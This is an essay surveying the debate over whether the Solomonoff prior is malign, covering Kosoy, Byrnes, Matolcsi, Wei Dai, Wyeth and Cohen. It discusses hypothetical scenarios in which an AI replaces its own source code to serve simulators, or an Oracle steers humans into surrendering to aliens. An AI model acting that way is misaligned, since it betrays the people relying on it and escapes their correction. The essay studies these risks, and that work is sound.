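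Sterkenburg also questions why anyone who has given up computability would still choose Solomonoff's prior. Some of its programs stop printing partway through, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than one. A mixture of all computable probability distributions would also learn every computable pattern, and its probabilities would add up to one. Sterkenburg shows that Solomonoff's larger class contains its own universal mixture, its supposed advantage, only for the probabilities of whole strings and not for the predictions derived from them.

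### The prior as the completion of Bayesian rationality

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the prior as the missing part of Bayesian rationality. The prior excludes no computable hypothesis, and choosing it requires no advance knowledge of the subject. Sterkenburg cites a similarly ambitious claim from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who write that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

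The defence is more persuasive when compared with the view that rationality requires only coherent beliefs and correct revision. On that view, a person who firmly expects the next emerald to be blue has made no mistake. Under the Solomonoff prior, this person is probably wrong, once someone has fixed an ordinary machine. The choice of machine might add an arbitrary constant of some hundreds of bits, but a camera can record billions, so the evidence would outweigh that choice for most everyday predictions.

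Malign hypotheses are an exception to this pattern. They make the same predictions as the intended hypothesis until the simulators choose to lie, so any advantage the machine gave to either hypothesis is still there when the lying starts. Rathmanner and Hutter's defence is therefore weakest in the case Christiano described.

### Which defects help the simulators?

The prior's uncomputability is probably not what makes it malign. Malign hypotheses are ordinary programs, and those that keep printing would also appear in the mixture of computable distributions that Sterkenburg thinks more natural. If anything, uncomputability makes the simulators' task harder, since they have to anticipate a calculation that nobody in their universe can complete. Neth's dilemma is a reason to doubt that anyone will use the exact prior, but it does not explain why simulators would do well in it.

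The freedom to choose a machine does help the simulators. In Xu's guesses, all but about 10 bits of the anthropic update come from ignoring users whose machines make the simulators' universe complicated. If everyone used one natural machine, only those 10 bits would remain. Losing the rest might reverse a close comparison, but not one in which the malign hypothesis leads by 90 bits for other reasons.

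A careful designer could in principle use the same freedom against them. Leike and Hutter rely on the fact that a universal prior stays universal when one adds any computable environment to it, with almost any weight. A designer who knew the intended hypothesis could give it half the total weight, and no malign hypothesis could then overtake it merely by predicting equally well. But such a designer would hardly need a prior, and one without that knowledge has to choose a machine and hope that it favours the intended hypothesis. Xu stresses that the argument requires only one civilisation that wants to interfere and whose universe is simple enough on the machine used.

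Sterkenburg's point about Occam's razor gives the distortion view its best support. The simulators' advantage depends on favouring short programs, but the guarantee of learning every computable pattern does not. Even so, it is hard to find weights that keep the guarantee and remove the advantage. The number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a gentler penalty on length, with the weight falling by less than half per bit, would make the total infinite. A steeper penalty would give the shorter hypothesis an even larger advantage. Reducing the weight of programs that contain simulators would require a way to recognise those programs, and their code does not describe the simulators.

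The lack of a penalty for running time also contributes, though it helps both the intended and the malign hypothesis. Both run a universe from its beginning to produce a few camera images. A penalty might hurt the malign hypothesis more, because its program must run the simulators' universe, including all their calculations about ours. Xu thinks that a malign hypothesis whose universe has very fast simulators could still outweigh the intended one.

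None of these defects explains why the intended hypothesis is penalized for including a bridge rule. A learner with a different formula would apply the same penalty if it preferred short hypotheses and had to predict its own observations. For this reason, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, denies that the Solomonoff prior is to blame.

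## The view that any Cartesian agent with a preference for simplicity is exposed

In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy recommends the post as a summary of the debate but disagrees with Xu about the cause of the problem. She thinks malign hypotheses threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that is a Cartesian agent. On her view, replacing the Solomonoff prior with a different formula would not solve the problem if the hypotheses were still about the agent's own observations.

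### The summoned Holy One

Kosoy makes her case with a story about a being who wakes up in a chalk circle, able to speak and reason but with no memories. Seven wizards, who call her the Holy One, tell her that they have spent thirty years on a spell to summon a godlike intelligence, because creatures from an Abyss are about to break into their world, Bayaria. The spell makes her strongly want to help whoever summoned her, and she soon understands Bayaria's laws well enough to repair the damage easily.

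But she can't stop wondering why she is the Holy One rather than one of the wizards, a milkmaid in a nearby village or a clump of water in the sea. The laws of Bayaria apply equally to all of them, so they don't answer the question. As a Cartesian agent, the Holy One wants a theory that predicts her own observations, which depend on both the laws and who she is.

She therefore studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to want. She finds that many of them would have a reason to simulate a world like Bayaria from her point of view. They would record the simulation in the simplest parts of their universe that they could control, so that she would conclude that she was inside it. She does, and decides that the simulators are the ones who truly summoned her. She estimates what they want and starts doing it. In an alternative ending, she works out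 how the simulators are likely to alter the simulation, and expects her world to depart from its apparent laws.

The Holy One finds the simulation hypothesis more probable because it gives a simple explanation of why the observations are hers. It doesn't explain Bayaria's laws any better, and those laws are already simple.

### The cost of a point of view

Kosoy described the mechanism in more detail in a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Even if the laws of physics are simple, they do not directly specify what a person will see after turning their head two degrees to the right. That also requires a bridge rule connecting the physics to the person's observations, which Kosoy thinks is extremely complex.

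Simulators can make a shorter rule possible. They run a simulation of the AI receiving its observations, then write the results into something that is easy to describe in their basic physics, such as their universe's equivalent of electron spins. The intended hypothesis doesn't explain why the data come from this AI's camera rather than from a clump of dust in outer space, so its program has to contain that fact. The malign hypothesis does explain it, because the simulators chose to target that AI.

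Kosoy supposes that this might save a hundred bits, which would make the odds in favour of the simulation about 10^30 to 1. Her figure is only illustrative, and the actual saving would depend on how well the simulators could guess whom to target.

Kosoy also gives an example without simulators. Someone throws a towel over the camera of an AI that has worked out the correct physics, and every pixel goes black. The towel may be blocking the light, or the laws of physics may have a special clause that changes the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, once all the pixels go black. A physicist would dismiss the second explanation because a law that depended on one particular camera would be contrived. For the Cartesian agent, that explanation is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, because the agent's program already calculates the pixels and needs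 little extra code to check whether they are all black.

The towel example supports Kosoy's claim that first-person hypotheses produce strange beliefs by themselves. The harm is limited, though, because the AI can discard the belief once someone removes the towel and physics turns out to be unchanged. Simulators are more dangerous because they can choose a moment when the correction will come too late.

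In Kosoy's example of such a moment, the simulators make something wonderful happen in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with one with different source code, and something horrible happen if it does not. The real AI expects the same outcomes, so it replaces itself. Nothing wonderful happens, which refutes the malign hypothesis, but by then the new AI is working for the simulators. Filan adds a version in which the AI never discovers the error. Like the agent with the dogmatic prior, it never departs from a certain policy because it expects terrible consequences if it does. Kosoy doubts that restricting an AI to forecasting would help, since the simulators could choose a forecast that led people to do something irreversible.

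### Three conditions

Kosoy concludes that the details of Solomonoff's formula don't matter much. The Holy One's mistake, if it is one, requires that she prefer simple explanations, use hypotheses that refer directly to her own observations and actions, and reason well enough to work out what simulators would do.

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposed the name "metacosmology" for the study that the third condition requires. This hypothetical field would ask which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the minds in those universes want, how their civilisations develop and what resources they have. The answers would give probabilities for specific simulation hypotheses. The Holy One cannot predict events in any of these universes in detail, because each is too complex, but she can estimate statistical properties of the whole collection.

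Kosoy thinks it is very dangerous to try to keep an AI safe by making sure it never becomes capable of metacosmology, because this protection would fail as the AI became more capable. People could instead study metacosmology themselves and use it to build what she calls an "atheist prior", which excludes simulation hypotheses, but she expects this to be very difficult in practice. She also warns that the knowledge could be hazardous to whoever has it, and that people would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

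Kosoy thinks that every powerful agent needs a preference for simplicity, so she expects the problem to extend to artificial neural networks and to speed priors, which penalise programs for running time as well as length. Xu describes a speed prior whose penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling of the time adds about as much to the penalty as one more bit of program. A program that ran a whole universe for 2^200 steps would be penalised by 200 bits, more than enough to cancel the advantage in Kosoy's illustration. But the Holy One does not run any universes, and if an AI can reach her conclusion by reasoning abstractly about simulators, the penalty might apply only to the time this reasoning takes.

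Kosoy's case for generality is weakest in its claim that any preference for simplicity is enough. Sterkenburg's shuffled list of hypotheses shows that a learner can favour short programs overall without favouring the shorter of two particular programs. For malign hypotheses to get more weight than the intended one, the learner's measure of simplicity must penalise the intended hypothesis for its bridge rule and penalise the simulators' alternative less. The Solomonoff prior imposes such a penalty by definition. A neural network might not, because nobody has written a bridge rule into it or measured how much complexity one would add. Kosoy has good reason to think the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's formula, but it does not follow that every learner that prefers simple explanations has it.

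Kosoy thinks that any robust defence probably has to abandon the Cartesian form of the hypotheses. She has developed a theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the world without reference to the agent's viewpoint.

### Why the prior gets the blame

If the cause lies elsewhere, the argument's constant focus on the Solomonoff prior needs explaining. Kosoy answers that a real AI's learning problem is not realisable.

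A real AI can't simulate its own world particle by particle, nor can it simulate a universe that contains a civilisation of simulators. The true world is therefore missing from its hypotheses, and the usual theory of learning offers few guarantees when that happens. Kosoy gave Filan an example in which a Bayesian learner receives a sequence of bits. One of its hypotheses is right about the even-numbered bits, but none is right about the odd-numbered ones. The learner may then fail to learn even the even-numbered bits, because Bayes's rule scores each hypothesis on all the data. A hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits can end up with the highest probability if it is less wrong about the odd ones.

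Solomonoff induction avoids the difficulty by assuming unlimited computation. Every computable universe is then a hypothesis, including those with simulators, and one can compare the lengths of their programs. Theorists chose it because it let them state the argument. According to Kosoy, the choice also created the illusion that the conclusion results from using Solomonoff induction. She adds that a Solomonoff inductor cannot exist in any universe it can learn, so it is incomplete even as an idealisation.

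She would prefer to analyse the problem with infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. Her review gives only an informal picture, which she finds compelling, and leaves the formal version for later, so no theorem shows that a bounded Cartesian agent would come to believe in simulators. Her diagnosis explains how the prior could be blamed unfairly, but it also takes the argument out of the only setting where the quantities to compare have exact definitions. If a bounded reasoner can only estimate what simulators would do, its errors might favour the malign hypothesis or count against it, and we can't tell which from the informal picture.

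### Would human motives resist the conclusion?

In a reply to the review, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, wrote that the Holy One does not reason as a human would. He shared Xu's intuition that these failures are strange and come from strange reasoning, and he attributed much of the strangeness to the spell, which makes her want to help whoever summoned her.

On Byrnes's account, people build a model of the world from what they observe, and they also receive examples of good things to do, which they connect with concepts in the model. A person in the Holy One's position would come to like the ideas of saving the cosmos, helping her summoner, and helping El'Azar, the wizards' leader. Normally all three lead to the same actions. If she came to believe that El'Azar was not her real summoner, she would feel conflicted, and the vivid motive of helping El'Azar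 would tend to outweigh the abstract one of helping her summoner. Byrnes was confident that no metacosmological argument could persuade him to stab members of his family. He also asked why El'Azar would bother to attach the Holy One's motives to the abstract idea of "my summoner".

Kosoy replied with a version of the stabbing case in which metacosmology makes Byrnes highly confident that he is in a simulation, and that the simulators will send his whole family to hell unless he stabs them. If he does stab them, they will come back to life and everyone will go to heaven. Stabbing them would still be counterintuitive, but people let surgeons cut them open and accept injections of substances derived from pathogens. Some have also done counterintuitive things because they believed a god would otherwise send them to hell. In her example, Byrnes still loves his family and would stab them for that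 reason.

Byrnes wanted a stronger safeguard for an AI than human instincts. He suggested that it could detect conflicts between its motives and keep looking for a plan that seemed good in every respect, or else stop and ask a human supervisor. Kosoy compared this to using a confidence threshold. An AI that stopped for every tiny conflict would never do anything, so the designer has to let it ignore hypotheses that seem improbable enough. If a malign hypothesis is 100 bits ahead, the intended hypothesis has a probability of less than one in 10^30, so even an AI that ignored only hypotheses below one in a trillion would ignore the intended one.

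Her reply is persuasive if the lead is that large. With a lead of 10 bits, the intended hypothesis would keep a probability of about one in a thousand, and an AI that stopped to ask at that level might still get some work done. Byrnes's point about motives is also limited, because it concerns what an agent does with a belief, not whether it forms the belief. Affection for El'Azar would not restrain a system that only makes predictions. Kosoy has separately argued, in an exchange with Christiano, that simulators could interfere with how an AI learns its values.

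### Would anyone be so confident?

Byrnes said he found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent confident in any metacosmological argument. Even if everything within the argument pointed to a simulation, he would still doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to be thinking about. A 5 percent chance that the approach is misguided would cap his confidence at about 95 percent, however many bits it seemed to provide. He also suspected that people who do extreme things for religious reasons usually have more direct motives, such as wanting to fit in or hearing a voice they take to be God's.

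Kosoy attributed his doubt to not actually knowing metacosmology. She asked him to imagine that it used the simulation hypothesis to explain detailed features of physics, such as the precise values of certain constants, and that no other explanation existed. Such evidence could be strong. Correctly predicting ten decimal digits that a rival theory left completely open would provide about 33 bits of evidence. In her story, however, the simulation hypothesis explains nothing extra about the laws of physics and is favored only because it explains the point of view. Someone who would accept a successful prediction in physics could still distrust an argument based only on point of view.

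An ideal Bayesian with the Solomonoff prior could not express Byrnes's doubt as he does, because its uncertainty consists only of the weights it gives its hypotheses. It never questions whether it should weight them by program length. Human reasoners do question such choices, and a capable AI that did so too might never reach the overwhelming confidence that Kosoy describes, but it would then differ from the agents in her argument in more than its prior.

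By this stage Byrnes was leaning towards preventing an AI from rethinking the nature of the universe without close supervision. The AI could learn an aversion to revising its basic concepts on such grounds, and stop to ask for clarification when the aversion conflicted with something it wanted. He thought this might be good enough for an early superhuman AI, if not for its successors. Kosoy could imagine such training but said it would not be trivial.

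They also disagreed about how much control programmers would have. Byrnes doubted that they could choose an AI's bridge rules, because evolution does not seem to have written any particular version into the human genome, and people learn whatever bridge rules they have. Kosoy answered that programmers do control which hypotheses the AI considers, because the specific code they write works well for some hypotheses and not for others.

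### The milkmaid's view

Byrnes asked whether Kosoy herself would come to believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology for long enough. If so, she would seem to side with the simulators on reflection. If not, a clever general reasoner can see through the argument, and a clever AI presumably could too. Kosoy had invented a theory meant to resist such hypotheses, and Byrnes asked why an AI could not invent it too, or read her post.

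Kosoy replied that the strength of the simulators' case depends on who is considering it. The Holy One has good reason to think that someone would simulate her point of view, because her decisions will determine Bayaria's future. A milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to think so, since simulators would gain little by deceiving her. An AI could therefore find the case convincing while its user, looking at the same world, did not.

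In the interview with Filan, Kosoy connected this with Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same prior, and whose opinions are common knowledge between them, must hold the same opinion. Two Cartesian agents do not share a prior, even if they use the same formula, because each applies it to its own stream of observations. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out their disagreeing permanently about whether they are in a simulation. Kosoy conjectures that agents without a privileged viewpoint would agree, but she has not proved it.

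If the milkmaid's bridge rule takes as many bits to specify as the Holy One's, and the Holy One's simulation hypothesis is 100 bits ahead, the milkmaid escapes only if simulators devote less than 2^-100 times as much effort to her as to the Holy One. That is possible if they have no interest in her. Kosoy allows that a milkmaid might also be convinced, though perhaps by a different class of simulation hypotheses. Kosoy's reply explains how an AI and its user could disagree, but it doesn't establish that human reasoning would resist simulators who did target a human.

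Kosoy suspects, more tentatively, that a Cartesian agent can learn on its own to reason without a privileged viewpoint. It would do this by adopting a hypothesis that is itself an agent, one that reasons in that way and tries to predict its host's observations. This inner agent has to be computationally simpler than its host, so the method is inefficient. Kosoy speculates that humans may do science like this, which might help explain why science took so long to begin and why people resisted evolution and the idea that the Earth isn't at the center of the universe.

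An AI that learned this way would gain some protection from simulators. But the inner agent would have its own aims, since it would want its hypothesis to gain weight, and two such agents inside different hosts would want different things. Kosoy thought this could conflict seriously with what people want, though she had not worked out detailed examples.

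## The view that a rational reasoner would reach the same belief

The Holy One concludes that she is in a simulation, and nothing in Kosoy's story shows that she is wrong. If many civilisations simulate beings in her position, most beings who wake up in such a circle live in simulations, and a good reasoner should conclude that she probably does too. On this view, malign hypotheses have a lot of weight because one of them is probably true.

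Wyeth used to hold a similar view. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he recalls his intuition that the Solomonoff prior was "doing epistemics properly", so its probabilities should track reality. He thought that if the prior gave real weight to the possibility of a simulation whose owners might interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too, and it would be wrong to call the simulators' influence an attack. A commenter on Xu's post suggested that reality itself is malign, and that designers should keep the prior and build agents that can cope with living in a hostile simulation. Another commenter thought the simulators' influence might be useful to someone who wanted to learn the values of agents in many universes. Xu replied that this could be an advantage for a moral realist, who thinks some values are objectively correct.

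### The Oracle and the alien treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run enough detailed simulations of people, most people with experiences like ours live in simulations. David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024) that this kind of reasoning leads to Christiano's result without the Solomonoff prior.

In Matolcsi's story, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest prediction of what will be observed. Neighbouring aliens demand territory. People ask the Oracle how likely it is that, in ten years, their President will approve of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, humans would win the war, and the demands are burdensome and unjust, so the President is more likely to approve of war.

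The Oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulations that contain only the Oracle and its observations, which Matolcsi calls "solipsist", take little computing power, so there could be millions of them for every real decision of this importance. Someone might run them to influence civilisations that rely on Oracles, by making Oracles in real universes conclude that they are probably in simulations. The Oracle works out which civilisations would do this and finds that the aliens' values are probably more common among them than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a President who regrets a war or is pleased with a treaty, and its answer favours giving in.

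The Oracle's answer is honest, and if the simulations exist, most copies of the Oracle will observe what it predicts. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that a reasoner can't infer anything about the simulators' values from being in a simulation, because a simulation could contain anything. Wyeth replied that the values of simulating civilisations might still have some regularities. Matolcsi also writes that all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that estimates what the possible simulators want and then serves those values. The Oracle could favour this outcome without knowing who the simulators are.

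Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing about the simulation hypothesis, he thought he was probably in a solipsist simulation. People rarely think about simulations, so moments spent doing so would be a tiny fraction of any simulation of the whole Earth. But simulators interested in the subject might run many small solipsist simulations of people thinking about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whole-Earth and solipsist simulations contain equally many moments, and that people think about simulations in one moment in a million in whole-Earth simulations and one in a hundred in solipsist ones. Someone having such a thought should then give odds of 10,000 to 1 that they are in a solipsist simulation. When Matolcsi is at the beach, his probability falls below one half. He thinks none of this should change what he does, because decisions should depend on expected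 values.

### Many copies or one simple location

Matolcsi thinks that his argument and Christiano's are otherwise the same, but they give the simulators different advantages.

| | Oracle story | Christiano's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Why the simulations outweigh the real world | There are many for each real decision | There may be only one, in a place with a very short description |
| Which simulators matter most | Those with the most computing power | Those whose universe has the shortest program |
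| Whom they target | Oracles that advise on pivotal decisions | Users who base important decisions on the prior |
| What they falsify | The President's later opinion | Data that arrive once the user relies on the predictions |

Counting copies works only if their number is finite. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and neither group would be the majority without some way of weighting them. One proposal gives a universe less weight the longer its description is, and gives a moment within it less weight the more bits it takes to locate. As Matolcsi understands it, the Solomonoff prior does the same for all the moments that match a reasoner's observations so far.

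Matolcsi finds this weighting intuitive for universes but "very wacky" for moments. Moments near a conspicuous event are easier to locate, so they count for more. A friend of his who accepts the theory said that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe was "surely a great benefit to our souls". It is easier to see why a rational reasoner would count copies than why they would give one copy more weight for being near something conspicuous.

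His version also avoids several objections to Christiano's. Simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, so it doesn't matter whether life can evolve in a very short program or control its simplest output channels. The Oracle doesn't have to calculate the Solomonoff prior either, because reasonable guesses about other civilisations are enough. But the conclusion now depends on the number of simulations, which nobody knows.

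### Wei Dai's comparison of description lengths

Wyeth at first thought that Occam's razor counted against the simulators. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied with a comparison of program lengths, which Wyeth quotes. It uses Wyeth's two universes, Predictoria, where someone uses the prior, and Adversaria, where a civilisation wants to influence the result. Both have the same deterministic laws but may have different starting conditions. Adversaria's civilisation has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each a full-scale physical copy of the planet with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. The shortest programs for the real planet and for one of the copies have these lengths:

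Real planet: K(P) + K(ICs_P | P) + K(Ptr_P | …)

Simulated copy: K(P) + K(ICs_A | P) + K(Ptr_Sim | …)

K(P) is the number of bits needed to specify the laws of physics, which is the same for both. K(ICs_P | P) is the number of further bits needed to specify Predictoria's starting conditions once the program contains the laws, and K(ICs_A | P) is the equivalent for Adversaria. The last term in each sum is a pointer to a location in the universe. Ptr_P locates the real planet and Ptr_Sim locates one copy, given everything already in the program.

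Neither program has to describe the simulation technology or the nanobots, because both arise when the program runs Adversaria forward from its starting conditions. If the starting conditions and pointers take about as many bits in both cases, each copy has about the same weight as the real planet. A trillion copies would then outweigh the real planet by about a trillion to one, a lead of 40 bits. Dai allows for civilisations that never run such simulations. If only one in a thousand runs them, the lead falls to about 30 bits.

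The size of the lead depends on the length of the pointers. If a program needs 200 bits of coordinates to find each copy and 200 bits to find the real planet, the copies lead by 40 bits. If some distinctive feature of the real planet's surroundings identifies it in 160 bits, the lead disappears. There are also few short pointers. A civilisation can put one simulation in the simplest place it controls, but not a trillion. In the discussion under his post, Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations would give a civilisation a trillion times the weight of running one.

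Dai concludes that people in Predictoria should constantly expect departures from their normal physics. Each time nothing unusual happens, they can rule out the simulations that would have changed something by then. But the simulators could stop each simulation some time after interfering and start a new one from an untouched copy of Predictoria as it is now, so Dai thinks the simulations' combined weight need not fall.

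Wyeth replies that the hypothesis also has to specify when the simulators interfere. Fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so easily specified moments eventually become rare. Predictoria should therefore learn that it is not in this kind of simulation. He accepts that this could take a long time and that fear of Adversaria might influence people for many years.

Dai's comparison supports the view that the belief is rational, because each simulation contains the whole planet. Everyone in Predictoria who makes the comparison should reach the same conclusion, whether or not the simulators care about them.

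### A constant that simulators prefer

In an exchange with Kosoy under another review of Xu's post, Christiano said it seemed bad for an AI to learn about the world by reasoning about other agents who reason about the world, when it could learn the same lessons directly. Kosoy asked him to suppose that the precise value of the fine-structure constant had an explanation in metacosmology. The explanation would be that simulators like to simulate this value, not that it allows life. She asked whether it would then be completely rational for the AI to reason about the world by reasoning about the simulators.

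The simulation hypothesis would gain weight if it could predict the constant's digits with fewer extra bits than listing them would take. A theory adjusted to fit the measured value would have to contain the digits, so it would save no bits. Nobody has found evidence like this, but it would be ordinary scientific evidence, and the milkmaid could use it just as well as the Holy One could.

The advantage from a bridge rule is different. In the invented comparison, positing simulators did not help explain our physical laws. The malign hypothesis was 90 bits ahead only because it had a shorter way to single out one camera, and that gives someone with a different camera no reason to believe in the simulators.

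A commenter on Xu's post made a similar distinction. If simulators gained weight because our universe was unusually valuable to them, the commenter would take this as an argument that we live in a simulation. But if they gained weight because they could more easily locate the data from an important decision, the commenter thought the prior would be penalising the true explanation only because nobody can read the data directly from the program that produces the universe.

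### "I think, therefore God exists"

Wyeth changed his mind in April 2025, after talking to other researchers at a conference. He had realised that the Solomonoff prior is not about reasoners who are part of the world, and "does not expect to be 'running on a computer'". Under the prior, it is therefore surprising that the observations come from a robot's sensors, and a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify this. Wyeth calls this surprise "apparently inappropriate". People already know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it.

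*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly argues that simulators can make the anthropic update because they know someone is feeding the data into a Solomonoff predictor, but Solomonoff induction can't make this update on its own. In the example with a 90-bit lead, the update saved the simulators 150 bits. A reasoner who already knew it was making an important decision could apply the same saving to the intended hypothesis, which would fall from 700 bits to 550. The malign hypothesis would remain at 610, so odds of 10^27 to 1 in its favour would become about 10^18 to 1 against it.

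Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for belief in God. In that argument, it seems unlikely that you would be a conscious being and not a rock, so perhaps a conscious being created the universe and takes a personal interest in you because you are like him. It would follow that you should work out what he wants and do it, or he might overturn the natural order to punish you. Wyeth shortens the argument to "I think, therefore God exists" and notes that Descartes, in a sense, tried to argue it.

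Wyeth's analogy is that a rock could not ask why it was a rock, so a person who asks why they are conscious should not be very surprised that they are. Philosophers disagree about what someone can infer from their own existence as an observer, but the analogy at least makes it doubtful that a rational person would reason as the Solomonoff prior does. Wyeth still thinks the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the argument that it is malign requires many things to be true of both universes.

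His change of mind also doesn't refute Matolcsi's argument. The Oracle knows that it is a machine and that people rely on its answers, but it still concludes that it is in a simulation because it expects so many copies to exist. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* likewise warns that "simulation warfare" would be a problem even for a predictor that knew it was part of the world.

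Another reader of Wyeth's post compared the simulators' influence to a trade. If the Solomonoff prior is correct, the simulators' universe matters more than the user's, and the user may be accepting a fair deal. If the prior gives too much weight to universes that are a few bits simpler, the trade is a scam. An error of 10 bits would exaggerate the importance of the simulators' universe about a thousandfold. The high probability the prior assigns to the simulators therefore can't show that believing in them is rational, because it depends on the weights in dispute.

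### The Oracle and the farmer

In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks the Oracle why it handed people over to their enemies. When the Oracle explains about the simulators, he asks why anyone who only wanted to influence Oracles would simulate a destitute farmer's life in such detail. He thinks he more likely lives in the real world, or in a full simulation with some other purpose. The Oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed, but it believes that the sentence it just heard is the only part of him that exists.

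Suppose that for each real crisis there are a million solipsist simulations and one full simulation. There are then 1,000,002 Oracles and two farmers. If each copy counts equally, the Oracle should assign a probability of about one in a million to being in the real world, while the farmer should assign one half.

The farmer and the Oracle can both be rational, because they have different evidence. The farmer knows that he exists, which rules out a solipsist simulation. He can't prove this to the Oracle, since simulators could generate anything he might say. Aumann's theorem doesn't require them to agree, because their opinions are not common knowledge if the Oracle doubts that there is a farmer.

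The farmer still has good reason to reject the Oracle's advice. If every copy of the Oracle gives the same answer, about a million of them are right, but the one in the real world may be wrong. A commenter on Matolcsi's post called the Oracle defective for this reason. People wanted correct predictions about their own world, but the Oracle's predictions are correct mainly in simulations that don't include those people.

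The farmer's confidence also depends on the simulators' choices. Matolcsi points out that it might be worth simulating everyone on Earth if this could influence the future of a universe. If there were a million full simulations for each real crisis, the farmer should conclude that he was probably in a simulation, as the people of Predictoria should in Wei Dai's comparison.

An Oracle that used the Solomonoff prior might become just as confident while expecting only one simulation, if that simulation made the Oracle's own observations much easier to locate. The farmer could then fairly object that the Oracle was treating it as remarkable that an Oracle's data came from an Oracle.

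## The view that malign hypotheses would not win

If simulators can't make their hypotheses outweigh the intended one, there is no distortion to explain or strange belief to defend. Critics have argued that simulators can't do this, citing the length of the programs, the fact that nobody can compute the prior, and the prior's error bound.

*Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* (2018) is an early attempt to argue for this view. Its pseudonymous author, X4vier, felt strongly that Christiano was wrong but had no formal refutation. Besides raising objections about output channels and computing requirements, which Xu's post later addressed, X4vier argued that simulators would compete with many other civilisations, would gain little influence, and might prefer to simulate happy copies of themselves.

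Christiano replied that if few civilisations try to manipulate the prior, each one that does gets a lot of influence, so more of them should try. By the time the rewards were too small to attract anyone else, manipulators would hold most of the weight. X4vier accepted his answers, but this one depends on the rest of Christiano's argument. If the malign hypotheses are 30 bits behind even when every civilisation takes part, they have about a billionth of the weight, however strong the incentive to take part.

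Christiano conceded that some data might be predictable only through an exact and very computationally intensive simulation of a particular history. In that case, the prior might be benign once conditioned on real data. He thought this would not help an agent that could only reason about the prior, because the agent could not tell whether a simulation matched its history exactly.

### Can the simulators find their output channel?

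In 2021 the AI researcher Michael Cohen answered Christiano's original post passage by passage. He described a machine that reads random bits from an input tape, runs the simulated universe on work tapes, and writes its predictions to an output tape that it can never read. Since the output tape has no effect on the work tapes, the simulators can learn everything about their physics without learning what the machine writes.

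For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine prints a 0. Cohen gave the example of a machine with 10 internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, all using binary symbols. It can be in 80 situations, and in each it might print 0, 1 or nothing. That makes 3^80 equally likely output rules, so a guess at the whole rule has about a 1 in 2^127 chance of being correct.

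Cohen concluded that a simple-looking spot in the simulators' universe is no more likely than any other to affect the output. If anything, simulators whose hypothesis had a lot of weight should expect the output to depend on complicated parts of their world, because a much simpler machine could reproduce what happens in a simple part. Influencing the complicated parts would mean changing things their civilisation cares about.

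Christiano argued that the simulators can get around the symmetry between 0 and 1 by sending the whole record along with the false bit. Suppose the user's data are 0110 and the simulators want the user to expect a 1 next. They send 01101 as a series of very energetic photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A machine that reads the frequencies the other way round prints 10010, which contradicts the user's first bit. Every machine that reads this signal and still fits the data therefore predicts a 1. The symmetry removes half of the machines, which is a penalty of one bit for the simulators.

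The simulators still have to guess which events the machine reads, but Christiano thought a machine was even less likely to read the user's camera. He gave Cohen the example of a universe whose physics is the Game of Life. The camera's data would be patterns of magnetism on a moving hard drive, and the machine would need a great many extra instructions to find them in the grid. A civilisation could put its message into the highest-energy events in its universe, spell it out in star-sized clumps of matter, and build copies in a huge number of places. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any plausible rule for reading the camera that was simpler than every rule for reading something a civilisation could control.

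Cohen withdrew part of his claim, conceding that the output is more likely to be something with a short description given the simulators' world, so writing a string somewhere in that world makes it slightly more likely to appear. He still thought this influence would be very weak and imprecise. But its weakness alone doesn't protect the user, because the intended hypothesis also needs a rule for reading one particular camera, which lowers its prior probability. If that rule is less probable than the simulators' best guess, the intended hypothesis still loses to the malign one.

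### An honest program with the same advantage

Cohen also objected that a program without agents might make the anthropic update in fewer bits, by including a direct instruction to keep only the strings that matter to decision-makers in important worlds. Such a program would have the simulators' main advantage without containing anyone who might lie.

Both programs must still single out one camera from the same set of important predictions, so the length this adds cancels out. The comparison then depends on the length of the direct instruction in one program and of everything needed to get simulators to do the same job in the other. Cohen estimated each part.

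| What the program must specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel that they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to predict for important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray the user | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with simulators | 96 | |
| Direct instruction to make the anthropic update | 30 | 18–100 |

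The best guesses put the honest program 66 bits ahead, which gives odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1 in its favour. But the ranges are very wide, and Cohen gave them as 50 percent intervals for what his own guess would be after an hour's thought. If we took the lowest figure in every row for the simulators and the highest for the direct instruction, the simulators would be 53 bits ahead.

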